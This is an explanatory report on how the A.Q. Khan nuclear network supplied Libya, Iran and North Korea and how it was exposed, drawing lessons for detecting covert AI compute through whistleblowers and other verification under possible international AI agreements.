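# How the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Network Was Exposed, and What It Suggests About Secret Multi-Party AI Projects

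## What was the A.Q. Khan network, and why compare it with secret AI development?

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who built his country's uranium-enrichment programme and then, from the mid-1980s, sold the same technology abroad with the help of mostly European businessmen. Iran, North Korea and Libya were the known customers. The business lasted until late 2003. In October, American and Italian authorities seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya, and in December Libya renounced its weapons programme. Khan confessed on television the following February. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and he was placed under house arrest.

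Nobody has published a complete record of what Khan sold. Laufer (2005) assembled the known dates in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, but cautioned that nobody could date Khan's activities without first knowing exactly what they were.

### The centrifuge, and how Khan came by it

Natural uranium contains only a small share of the type of atom that can keep a chain reaction going, and enrichment raises that share. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium in gas form by spinning it very fast. One machine achieves very little, so a weapons programme needs thousands of them. In the Carnegie Council talk *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), Gordon Corera, then the BBC's security correspondent, pointed out that uranium enriched to around 5 per cent will fuel a power station, and that the same machines will produce material for a bomb if they keep running. Centrifuge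 technology is therefore dual-use: it has both ordinary civil uses and a restricted one.

Khan met it on the civil side. He had moved to Europe in 1961 to study, and in May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch firm that did work for Urenco, the consortium through which several European countries enrich uranium. Pakistan had lost its eastern half in a war with India a few months before, and in May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. That September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his expertise. In Corera's account the answer was that he should go back to his job and collect what he could. Late that year Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuge designs, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to them. (Khan and his supporters rejected the word theft and said that he had simply learned a great deal there.)

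On 15 December 1975, Khan left abruptly for Pakistan. According to Laufer, he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The contacts may have been as valuable as the blueprints, since each company already made or stocked something Pakistan needed. Corera told the Carnegie Council that Khan's buyers visited businessmen at home with the drawings, asked the price of a part, and then offered more. The higher price secured the part and gave the supplier a reason to keep quiet.

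Khan founded his own laboratory in July 1976, and it first enriched uranium in April 1978. Its centrifuge, the P-1, was adapted from one of the German designs. A later model, the P-2, came from the other and could spin about twice as fast. The network went on to sell both centrifuges.

The move from the P-1 to the P-2 left Khan with parts he no longer needed. In the mid-1980s he also reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan's programme required. The surplus went out through many of the channels that had brought the parts in. In *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Daniel Salisbury describes the resulting network as a hybrid that drew on the technology of a state programme and on the private firms that had served that programme since the 1970s.

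It is harder to say who was in charge. Pakistan's government maintains that Khan acted independently and without its knowledge. Corera mostly agrees that Khan acted alone, but thinks Pakistani officials had a good idea of what was going on with North Korea. The businessmen also did more than carry out Khan's orders. Khan did not attend the first big sale to Iran and received less than a quarter of the proceeds, so the businessmen may have driven that deal as much as he did.

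### The customers

In that first sale, in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs. Iran then tried to obtain the parts on its own, struggled, and came back around 1993 for machines and components. According to Laufer, Khan had reportedly shipped more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995, first for the P-1 and later for the P-2. Pakistan's government disputes this and dates the last shipments to 1991. Corera puts the last known contact at about 1999.

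In late 1990, Khan appears to have offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment, with European goods routed through a company he owned in Dubai. The evidence is an Iraqi memo that inspectors found five years later, and investigators never settled whether it was authentic. Iraq seems to have turned him down because it suspected a sting by a Western intelligence service. Khan also had contacts with Syria, but even less is known about them.

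The North Korean deal has the least certain dates. Pakistan began cooperating with North Korea on missiles in 1992, and Khan's laboratory was one of the laboratories involved. Khan visited North Korea at least 13 times before his confession. The usual interpretation is that he traded centrifuge technology for missile technology, with the first nuclear transfers around 1997, though Laufer calls that date highly uncertain. Salisbury's RUSI commentary puts the quantity at around two dozen centrifuges, plus measuring equipment, in about 2000.

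The sale to Libya was by far the network's largest and required the most people. In 1997 Libya received 20 complete P-1 centrifuges and the parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two P-2s as demonstration models and ordered components for another 10,000. At roughly 100 parts per machine, that order came to about a million parts. The network also supplied uranium in gas form and a design for a nuclear weapon. Earlier customers had mostly received second-hand Pakistani equipment, but there wasn't enough of it to fill Libya's order, so the network took on manufacturers in several countries.

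### Why anyone would compare this with AI

Many people could expose a secret project that needs a million parts from many firms. Some researchers who design international agreements on AI hope the same will be true of secret computing projects.

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips. Unlike software, these chips are expensive physical objects that can be traced, so most proposals for an international limit on AI rely on regulating them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is among the strictest. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and required approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would report the chips they already had, and the coalition would track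 new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

Covert AI compute here means a large stock of AI chips that someone builds up or runs in secret, in breach of an agreement that requires its owner to declare or limit it. Someone would have to get the chips out of the tracked supply, move them, house them in a building with enough power and cooling, and run them. Different firms usually do these jobs. If the owner cannot do without those firms, the result is a multi-party breach, meaning a violation that needs the help of several independent firms, people or states. Libya's purchase was a clear case, because Libya had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to seek nuclear weapons and could not have assembled a centrifuge plant alone. A state with its own chip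 industry might not need as many outsiders.

The importance of those outsiders depends partly on what the other side can see for itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposed agreements and concluded that enforcement would break down first in the search for hidden sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 chips, so a site could hold several hundred times the permitted number and still be too small for satellites to find reliably.

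Human sources are the obvious way to fill such a gap. Five of the eight proposals include whistleblower protections, and six include satellite surveillance. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, citing strong precedent as one reason. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects. It also suggests sting operations against researchers and chip owners who might be willing to help such projects, the kind of operation Iraq seems to have feared in 1990.

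However, Koopmanschap and Barten noticed that smaller facilities employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces of every kind, including human ones. People may therefore be least likely to talk about the same facilities that satellites are least likely to detect. The Khan network is a useful precedent for testing whether somebody will talk, because it was large, ran for well over a decade, involved many independent parties, and left court, police and intelligence records from which we can work out who exposed it.

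### No such agreement is in force

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits large AI computing clusters or requires their owners to declare them. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their draft did not yet exist, and recent events bear them out. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable US–Chinese limit might not be achievable.

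Governments have agreed to less so far. Later that month the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. On 19 November Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said afterwards that the two favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not gone into what the phrase meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite, saying they agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

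Other initiatives have different aims. In November, ten countries, including the United States, Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed a San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails, which concern human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, but do not cap computing.

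The United States restricts which AI chips China may buy, and it tightened those rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A firm that evades these export controls breaks US law but does not breach a treaty. The comparison with Khan therefore concerns how a breach would come to light if states one day signed an agreement.

### Turning and outside detection

A secret project can come to light through a participant or an outsider. The two can be hard to tell apart, so the terms need careful definition.

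A participant is any person, firm or state that takes part in a secret project, whether or not it knows the purpose. A knowing participant knows that the purpose is forbidden. Turning is a participant's deliberate disclosure to an authority for any motive, including money, fear or conscience. It takes four forms: volunteering information, becoming an informant after recruitment by an intelligence or police service, cooperating only after arrest, and confession by a customer state, as when Libya disclosed its programme.

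Outside detection is discovery without a participant's help, through means such as intercepted messages, satellites, customs checks or inspections. For example, in February 2003, international inspectors first saw the enrichment site at Natanz in Iran. Their Iranian escort credited the country's progress to information from the internet. But one of the inspectors, Trevor Edwards, had worked at Urenco in the 1970s and recognised the machines down to the millimetre, so he knew where the design came from without a participant telling him.

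The inspectors went to Natanz after an Iranian opposition group had publicly exposed the site in 2002. If the group got its information from someone who worked there, this case also began with an insider turning. The seizure of a ship in October 2003 is similarly hard to classify as outside detection because, according to RUSI's account, Western intelligence had moles inside the network by then. The seizure was attractive partly because it let the Americans and British show what they knew without exposing some of their sources. It is sensible to classify each case by where the decisive information came from, regardless of who made the stop or arrest.

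Leniency is a promise to reduce or waive punishment for a participant who reports. The first to report usually gets the best terms. The offer can only work on people who know they have something to report, such as a partner who is losing his nerve or is already under arrest. A machine shop that believes its order is for the oil industry might tell the authorities about an odd customer, but it has no crime to confess and so no reason to seek leniency.

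## Who supplied Libya's enrichment plant, and what did each supplier know?

Libya's suppliers ranged from men who had worked with Khan since the 1970s to machinists who thought they were making parts for the oil industry and so had little to report.

Nobody knows exactly how many people were involved. *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, by David Albright and Michael Rietz, puts the number at "upwards of 50 key people". Albright is a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research organisation in Washington, and Rietz is a German lawyer on its board. They wrote the paper after attending what appeared to be the last trial of network members, in Switzerland in 2012. They did not list the 50 or explain who counted as key, but the figure presumably leaves out most of the people who machined, packed and carried the parts.

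### How the network split up the order

*The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes the plant Libya wanted as turnkey, meaning that the seller hands it over ready to run. The package included 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, training for Libyans, and a workshop that could make more centrifuges. Normally only a state, or a large corporation with its government's full support, can sell a turnkey enrichment plant. The plant could have produced enough material for more than ten bombs a year.

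Early information from Libya pointed to about half a dozen key workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, according to Albright and Hinderstein's earlier *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005). The network chose each workshop for the kind of part it could make. A workshop typically imported metal, machinery or half-finished pieces, made the part, and sent it to Dubai with a false certificate naming the final user. The network then repackaged the parts and sent them to Libya. An honest workshop might therefore know only which part it had made and the Dubai address it had shipped to, and the firm that sold it the metal might know even less.

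One centrifuge component passed through several countries before it reached Libya. In November 2001 a Malaysian firm bought aluminium from a dealer in Singapore and had it sent to Kirag, a Swiss company that machined it into housings for centrifuge motors. The housings went to Turkey, where another branch of the network installed the motors, and then to Libya. ISIS's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) traces this route from the dealer's papers, which do not establish what Kirag thought it was making.

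### Dubai and the men who ran the orders

Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled much of the trade. Most of what we know about his role comes from the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), which relies heavily on what Tahir told them. He took over his family's company, SMB Group, when his father died in 1985, and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. He got to know Khan there and also met the European middlemen who supplied Khan's centrifuge parts.

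Tahir said that he shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995, and that the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases. He was with Khan in Istanbul in 1997 when Libyan representatives asked for centrifuges. He must have known what the Libyan order was for.

Tahir told the police that the network had no rigid hierarchy and no head or deputy head. The Washington Times (2007) described it as a multinational company with Khan as its president and Tahir as his chief of staff. Tahir had an obvious reason to play down his rank, though he may have been partly right. Several suppliers had known Khan longer than Tahir had and ran their own businesses, but they depended on Tahir for orders, payment and shipping.

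For those he used front companies, which hide who is really buying, selling or paying. Laufer lists two in Dubai, SMB Computers and Gulf Technical Industries. According to the Malaysian factory's records, all four of its shipments went to a third Dubai firm, Aryash Trading Company. The police also found a packing list from August 2002 addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, but a Swiss consultant at the Malaysian factory had the goods sent to another company, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory.

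Dubai suited this sort of transshipment (moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination) because its free-trade zone had few meaningful controls. Most of the items found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some more than once.

Peter Griffin, a British businessman who had long supplied Pakistan's nuclear programme, set up Gulf Technical Industries in June 2000. His son Paul later took over running it. According to Tahir, Griffin drew up the plans for Workshop 1001, the code name for the factory where Libya would make its own centrifuge parts. Tahir said Griffin supplied a lathe and an Italian furnace for the factory, and twice arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians to take courses in Spain.

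Much of the equipment for Workshop 1001 came from or through Spain and Italy, and it was not necessarily on any list of controlled nuclear goods. Albright and Hinderstein thought the workshop was originally meant to make centrifuges to replace broken ones or add to the existing ones. But if the network failed to deliver some part of the original order, Libya might have had to make that part there too.

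### Switzerland, Germany, South Africa and Turkey

The Tinners were a Swiss family of engineers. Friedrich, the father, had worked with Khan since the 1970s. He made some centrifuge components, ordered others from companies around Europe, and arranged their shipment to Dubai. His son Urs oversaw production in Malaysia. His other son, Marco, handled the family company's accounts and owned a firm that exported machines to the Malaysian factory.

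All three pleaded guilty in 2012. They admitted knowing as early as 1998 or 1999, some years before they began working for the CIA, that they were helping Libya's nuclear weapons effort. The judges presented evidence that Tahir had paid them 22.5 million Swiss francs.

Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer living in Switzerland, had worked for Leybold Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum equipment that supplied several secret nuclear programmes before it reformed in the early 1990s. Lerch was responsible for the system that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and draws it out again. The Washington Times put his contract at 27 million euros, but its account is loosely written and is weak evidence for such an exact figure. A German court later convicted him.

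Lerch had the system built in South Africa. He worked with Gerhard Wisser, a German who ran a firm there called Krisch Engineering, and Wisser's Swiss colleague Daniel Geiges. Tradefin Engineering, which Johan Meyer co-owned, did the manufacturing. Tradefin also tried to make the P-2's rotor, the part that spins, but failed. South Africa's Mail & Guardian reported that when police raided the firm in September 2004, they found 11 shipping containers of components for an enrichment plant, along with the paperwork.

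Meyer admitted to prosecutors that he had known the equipment was for a uranium-enrichment plant. Wisser told German police in 2004 that his company had done no business with Libya, according to the Mail & Guardian, but in September 2007 he pleaded guilty to making components for enrichment plants in Libya and Pakistan. He named Khan, Tahir and Lerch as the people he had worked with. US Embassy Pretoria's *AQ Khan Trial* (2007), a cable to Washington, records the plea.

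Turkish workshops assembled motors and power supplies from parts they imported from Europe and elsewhere. Tahir named two Turkish suppliers. Selim Alguadis, an engineer who had reportedly known Khan since the 1980s, provided electrical cabinets and voltage regulators. Gunas Jireh, who had once worked for Siemens, provided aluminium castings and a dynamo.

By December 2003 Libya had received many P-2 components, but not enough to assemble one complete machine. No rotors had arrived under the order. The rotor was the hardest part to make and the hardest to pass off as something else. Tradefin, whose co-owner knew the purpose, tried to make rotors, while the Malaysian factory that was given the cover story made stationary parts. Perhaps the network needed people it could trust to make the distinctive parts, but could deceive the people who made the rest. A second Malaysian firm, discussed below,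 is an exception, though very little about it is public.

### The factory in Malaysia

The best-documented supplier is Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, in Shah Alam, Malaysia. Malaysian police began investigating it in November 2003, after CIA and MI6 officers told them that boxes with SCOPE's logo had turned up on a ship bound for Libya. The police published their findings in February 2004.

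In 2001, Tahir planned to make the components in Turkey with Jireh, but he changed his mind and offered the work to SCOPE, a subsidiary of the oil-services company Scomi Group. He described it as a contract for oil and gas parts for Dubai, and SCOPE's staff believed him.

SCOPE had about 30 permanent employees, so the police were right to call it a small factory. According to a Taipei Times article describing a press tour of the site, SCOPE built the factory to fill Tahir's order. The manager said 15 Malaysian contractors did the work and left when the contract ended.

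In April 2002, Urs Tinner became SCOPE's full-time technical consultant on Tahir's recommendation. He bought and installed the machines and recommended the metal. According to the police, SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of Bikar Metal, a German supplier. They said the purchase worried nobody at SCOPE because no export rules covered the metal. Finished parts left for Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

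Tinner took back the drawings each time a component was finished. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted that. Many also remembered him erasing technical drawings from the factory's computer. He left in October 2003, the month of the seizure, and reportedly took the computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him.

The order was worth an estimated 13 million Malaysian ringgit, or about US$3.4 million. Laufer's chronology puts the contract at $13 million, which looks like the ringgit figure with the wrong currency. The police counted 14 types of part in SCOPE's records but wrote later in the same document that SCOPE had made only 12, without explaining the difference. Albright and Hinderstein calculated that SCOPE supplied 15 per cent of the components meant for Libya, which is consistent with 14 of the roughly 100 types in each machine.

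SCOPE's fee was small compared with what Tahir paid the Tinners. The sums aren't strictly comparable, because the Tinners supplied more kinds of goods over a longer period. But the network would have had less need to pay extra for silence at a factory that didn't know there was anything to hide.

### Did SCOPE's managers know?

The police concluded that SCOPE's management did not know what the parts were for. They said management considered the order a legitimate business deal and that Tahir and Tinner never disclosed the parts' purpose. To an untrained eye, the parts looked like components for the petrochemical or water-treatment industries. The police added that SCOPE could not have made a whole centrifuge and that the order was a one-off.

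Malaysia had good reasons to want this finding. SCOPE's majority shareholder was Kamaluddin Abdullah, the son of Prime Minister Abdullah Ahmad Badawi. Malaysiakini's *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark*, citing the New York Times, reported that Tahir and Kamaluddin had been friends since the mid-1990s and that Tahir had held a stake in Scomi through his wife. The prime minister was briefed on the case three days after the CIA and MI6 visit and ordered a detailed and transparent investigation. But parts of the police report read like a legal defence, arguing at length that neither SCOPE nor Malaysia had broken any law or treaty and that most of the people involved came from Europe.

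Azizah Ismail, who led Malaysia's opposition National Justice Party, accused the government of defending SCOPE as though the state owned it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Malaysian Opposition Accuses Prime Minister of Nepotism*. The opposition also demanded a parliamentary inquiry. Dawn's *Malaysia faces US sanctions* (2004) quoted the prime minister as calling the affair "this one small incident".

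The finding could be correct even though it suited the government, and at first some well-informed outsiders seemed to agree with it. John Bolton, then a senior US State Department official, appeared to accept SCOPE's explanation in February 2004, according to Dawn's *N-trading*. A year later, Albright and Hinderstein wrote that SCOPE's owners "seemed unaware" of the network's activities.

The Singapore dealer's invoices make the police account harder to accept in full. ISIS obtained hundreds of them in 2004 and published a small selection in 2010. One, from June 2002, bills Urs Tinner at SCOPE for aluminium tubes intended for P-1 rotors. That metal was on the control lists for dual-use nuclear goods and usually needed a licence. According to ISIS, a Malaysian company near SCOPE turned the tubes into rotors. The police had stressed that SCOPE could not make rotating parts, but did not mention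 the nearby company.

Tinner also had help with the buying. The papers show that Shamsul Bahrin Rukiban, a Malaysian at SCOPE, dealt with the Singapore firm too. That doesn't prove Rukiban knew what the metal was for, since someone in purchasing can order what a consultant specifies without asking why.

The US government went much further. In January 2009 it determined that Rukiban and Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain, Scomi Group's chief executive, were among those who had contributed "with requisite knowledge" to a state's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons or the material for them. The US State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009) reports this finding but does not give the evidence for it. Kamaluddin is not on the list. The United States lifted the sanctions on Zain in 2011, according to the US State Department's *Lifting of Sanctions on Person Associated With the A.Q. Khan Nuclear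 Procurement* (2011).

Albright's view seems to have hardened as well. In 2012 he and Rietz listed the directors and employees of SCOPE and Scomi among the people involved with the network who had never been prosecuted. They offered no new evidence about any particular director, and it seems unfair to accuse every employee.

The police were probably right that the shop-floor workers did not know what they were making. Tinner would have had less reason to hide his drawings from people who already knew what they showed, although he may also have wanted to stop anyone copying them or using them as evidence. The case that the managers did not know is weaker. The police cleared them as a group, partly on the word of a company and a middleman who both had something to lose, while the United States accused two men on evidence it has not published.

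SCOPE had also arranged its business so that it wouldn't find out what the parts were for. A spokeswoman told reporters that Gulf Technical Industries never said and SCOPE never asked. The company did not check its clients' backgrounds, and its contracts protected it if a client turned out to be breaking the law. According to Energy News Bulletin's *scomi sullied libyan nuclear scandal*, Scomi said it had no reason to suspect the parts had another use, because the oil industry uses thousands of aluminium and steel components. The spokeswoman added that SCOPE would have no reason to refuse a similar order in future.

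### Why specialists could not identify the parts

The police showed photographs of the seized components to Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Board and its nuclear research institute. Specialists at both had difficulty confirming that the parts came from a centrifuge. The board replied that the parts could belong to many industrial or household devices, and that nobody could tell which without seeing all or much of the assembled machine.

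This is plausible. People can't tell what a flange or a length of tube is for until they see it next to the parts it fits. The inspector who recognised Iran's centrifuges at Natanz was looking at the machines themselves and had once worked with the original design. SCOPE's machinists had neither advantage. They handled 14 kinds of part out of about 100, and the only man in the building who certainly knew how the parts fitted together was taking the drawings away.

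The test was not very demanding, however. The specialists worked from photographs, came from a country with no enrichment industry, and answered to a government that would have welcomed their conclusion. US and European officials told reporters that the parts were highly sophisticated and would have few uses outside enrichment. An experienced centrifuge engineer would probably have recognised them, but there is no sign that SCOPE employed one apart from Tinner.

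If a SCOPE machinist had become uneasy and gone to the police in early 2003, he could have described a large order for a trading company in Dubai and a secretive Swiss consultant, Tinner, who wiped his files. But Tinner had already given an innocent explanation for the secrecy, and many legitimate customers use trading companies. Malaysian law did not control the parts, so the police would have had no obvious offence to investigate. The police themselves argued that anyone looking at the components would first have needed to know that a secret network was supplying Libya.

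The machinist's story would have been much more useful to an agency that was already watching Tahir, which could have used the name of a factory and a shipping date. A deceived participant can therefore add to an existing investigation but is unlikely to start one.

Many deceived firms also had little motive, from either conscience or fear of punishment, to check the cover story. Albright and Hinderstein noted that many suppliers were in countries whose authorities rarely examined exports or encouraged questions about their final use.

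### Who knew

The table below grades the main suppliers. Guilty pleas and admissions to prosecutors are the best evidence. The 2009 American findings followed a review of about four years, but they name people without explaining how the government knew. Tahir's statements are useful on who supplied what, though he had an interest in spreading the blame.

| Country | Firm or person | Contribution | What they knew | Evidence |
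|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | B.S.A. Tahir | Placed orders, paid suppliers, shipped goods through Dubai | Knew | Told the Malaysian police he was present when Libya asked for centrifuges |
| Switzerland | Friedrich, Marco and Urs Tinner | Made and bought components; ran production in Malaysia | Knew | Guilty pleas, which Albright and Rietz heard in court |
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch | Responsible for the system that moves uranium gas in and out | Knew | German conviction; Wisser's plea; US finding |
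| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser (Krisch Engineering) | Worked with Lerch on the gas system | Knew | Guilty plea, reported by US Embassy Pretoria |
| South Africa | Johan Meyer (Tradefin) | Built the gas system; tried to make rotors | Knew | Admission to prosecutors |
| South Africa | Daniel Geiges | Engineer working with Wisser | Probably suspected at first, knew later | His own account to a journalist; US finding |
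| United Kingdom | Peter and Paul Griffin | Gulf Technical Industries; Peter also planned and equipped Workshop 1001 | Knew, according to the US government | US finding; Tahir on Peter's role; no prosecution |
| Turkey | Selim Alguadis | Electrical cabinets and voltage regulators | Knew, according to the US government | US finding; Tahir's statements |
| Turkey | Gunas Jireh | Castings and a dynamo | Probably suspected | Tahir had planned to make the components with him |
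| Singapore | Bikar Metal's subsidiary | Aluminium | Unclear | Some of the metal was on control lists, according to ISIS |
| Malaysia | SCOPE and Scomi managers | Took the contract | Disputed | Police cleared them; the US accused two men and later lifted sanctions on one |
| Malaysia | SCOPE's machinists | Made 14 (or 12) types of part | Deceived | Staff accounts; Tinner's concealment of drawings |

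Absence from the American sanctions list does not prove that a supplier was innocent. The list omits all three Tinners, who later admitted their guilt. In press guidance cabled to its embassies, the US State Department prepared a "no comment" in case anyone asked whether the Tinners had been left out because they were American spies. The department also explained that it had not sanctioned companies that no longer operated, so a front company's absence is very weak evidence of its innocence.

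The list includes two Turkish companies and another Turk, Kursad Zafer Cire, but not Jireh. A Turkish c sounds like an English j, so the surname may be the same, but the first names are different. The table therefore relies on Tahir for Jireh, and the grade is only "probably suspected".

Most of those who knew, or whom the United States accused of knowing, had been in the trade for years. The Malaysian police believed that some suppliers knew the purpose, and these were mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, when Pakistan was still building up its own programme. A supplier who had sold Khan parts for Pakistan's bomb needed little explanation when the next order came, and if he went to the authorities, he would have had to explain the earlier orders too.

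Some of the suppliers also tried to justify what they did. The journalist Steve Coll interviewed several of them for the *New Yorker*, and George Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, quotes from the interviews in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006). Griffin recalled British customs investigators asking how he could help Pakistan get the bomb. He said he had replied that the world would be safer if everybody had a big stick than if only a couple of people did. Perkovich thought that greed was the main motive and that such arguments came afterwards.

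Geiges seems to have had doubts about the work before he knew what it was for. He was in his sixties and three years from retirement when it arrived, and he told Coll that "rocking the boat at that stage was simply not an option". As he saw it, he could do the job as well as possible or go to the authorities. If he went to them and the work turned out to be legal, he would look a fool. He also expected that going to them would lose him his job and part of his pension, and he thought no other employer would hire him.

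Two years into the work, he realised the customers must be in the Middle East. He then told himself the plant was so small that its owner would need about 200 years to catch up with Israel.

Geiges was facing charges when he gave this interview, so he had good reason to present himself as a worried employee rather than a willing partner. The American government counted him among those who had helped knowingly. Still, the consequences he described were realistic for an engineer near retirement, and would have been much the same whether he knew the purpose or only suspected it.

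## Why did earlier warnings not stop the network?

Dutch officials were suspicious of Khan by 1975, 28 years before the seizure that exposed his network. More warnings followed, and they failed for three reasons. Some recipients disbelieved or misread them. Others believed them but cared more about something else. And intelligence services sometimes preferred to keep watching Khan rather than stop him. It is often hard to tell which reason applied, partly because important records have disappeared.

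### The colleague who reported Khan

Geiges kept quiet because he expected to lose his job if he went to the authorities. Frits Veerman, a technical photographer who worked with Khan at FDO in the 1970s, reported his suspicions, and FDO fired him.

Veerman was a bystander, although Khan seems to have tried to recruit him. The fullest official account is *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo by lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK). According to the memo, Veerman first raised the alarm in 1975 with an anonymous phone call to FDO's parent company. He told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague, and called her again when he saw no result. The lawyers could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In 1976, during a car journey with his manager, he said he was surprised that a foreign colleague was seeing information for which he himself had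 needed security clearance. He kept it vague because he knew that the manager and Khan were on good terms.

Veerman made his first specific report in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left for Pakistan. He spoke to the parent company's management, with an officer of the BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, in the room. He said that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, and that he had received more than one offer of a free ticket to Pakistan. On another visit to Khan's home, he had gathered that the people there wanted information about the centrifuge project and expected him to supply it. (The official record puts this visit in mid-1976, when Khan had already gone, so the date is probably wrong.)

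In 1977 Khan wrote to Veerman asking for photographs of things that were state secrets. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. He later told the BVD that he had been repeatedly pressured to hand it over and told it would be better to burn it, because it could endanger FDO if the police saw it. He refused, and in July 1979 he gave the BVD his original letters from Khan.

By then he had lost his job. In October 1977, FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, saying it had too little work, and he left on 1 July 1978.

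Two Dutch bodies later disagreed about why Veerman was dismissed. In 1986 the national ombudsman found FDO's explanation plausible and saw no direct link between the dismissal and what Veerman had told the BVD. In July 2020 the Huis voor Klokkenluiders, the Dutch whistleblower authority, reported that FDO had plausibly dismissed him for reporting espionage. It also thought his reports had led FDO to change his duties before the dismissal, according to the interior minister's answers to an MP in *Genoegdoening voor atoomklokkenluider Frits Veerman* (Van Raak and Ollongren, 2020).

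The authority had no power to examine the government's conduct, so the ministry did that itself. Veerman said that the BVD and the police had questioned him about 30 times. The ministry's lawyers found records of three interviews with the BVD and one with the police. They found no sign of intimidation, but admitted that few documents or witnesses remained after more than 40 years. In *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), a letter to parliament, the minister praised Veerman, who had died the previous February, for doing his civic duty and regretted his long wait for recognition, but refused compensation.

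Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book on the case, doubts that the affair could have ended in 1975 if somebody had listened to Veerman, and the dates support him. The anonymous calls were easy to ignore, and the detailed report came too late to keep Khan in the Netherlands.

The warning came early enough to be useful. Khan had founded his laboratory only weeks earlier and still needed parts from European firms. A quick investigation might have established what he had taken and allowed officials to warn the firms he was likely to approach. But a Dutch government working group did not report on the case until 1979. In January 1980 a British MP, Tam Dalyell, asked why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain, their partner in Urenco, about the security breach. According to Hansard (1980), the British parliamentary record, the prime minister replied that the working group had examined how far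 Dutch officials understood the significance of Khan's activities.

### What the Dutch already suspected

There were other warnings besides Veerman's. According to Laufer, Dutch intelligence began monitoring Khan soon after he joined FDO because he kept asking about technical matters unrelated to his own work. In October 1975, FDO moved him away from enrichment work as the authorities grew more concerned. He had reportedly asked suspicious questions at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland.

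At least some officials took the danger seriously, but FDO, Khan's employer, had been lax about its secrets. Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo many times without official clearance, with FDO's agreement. He also offered to have his wife translate classified reports into English, and took them home. The detail about the translations comes from the working group's secret report of July 1979, which the Dutch radio programme VPRO Argos obtained and described in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005).

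The working group concluded that Khan could have collected everything FDO knew about centrifuges, possibly including the 4M, the newest design at the time. Argos argued that he certainly knew about the 4M, because the report's annexes list his assignments on it. The government published a report on the affair in 1980 but kept this material from parliament. Members who asked for the secret papers in January 2005 waited a year to see them.

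### Did the CIA ask the Dutch to let Khan go?

In August 2005 Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, offered another explanation for why the Dutch had not arrested Khan. Lubbers was economy minister in 1975 when he received information that Khan was stealing enrichment secrets. He said the CIA wanted everything the Dutch knew but asked them not to hold Khan. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* quotes his summary of the American position: "Let him go, we will follow him and get more information."

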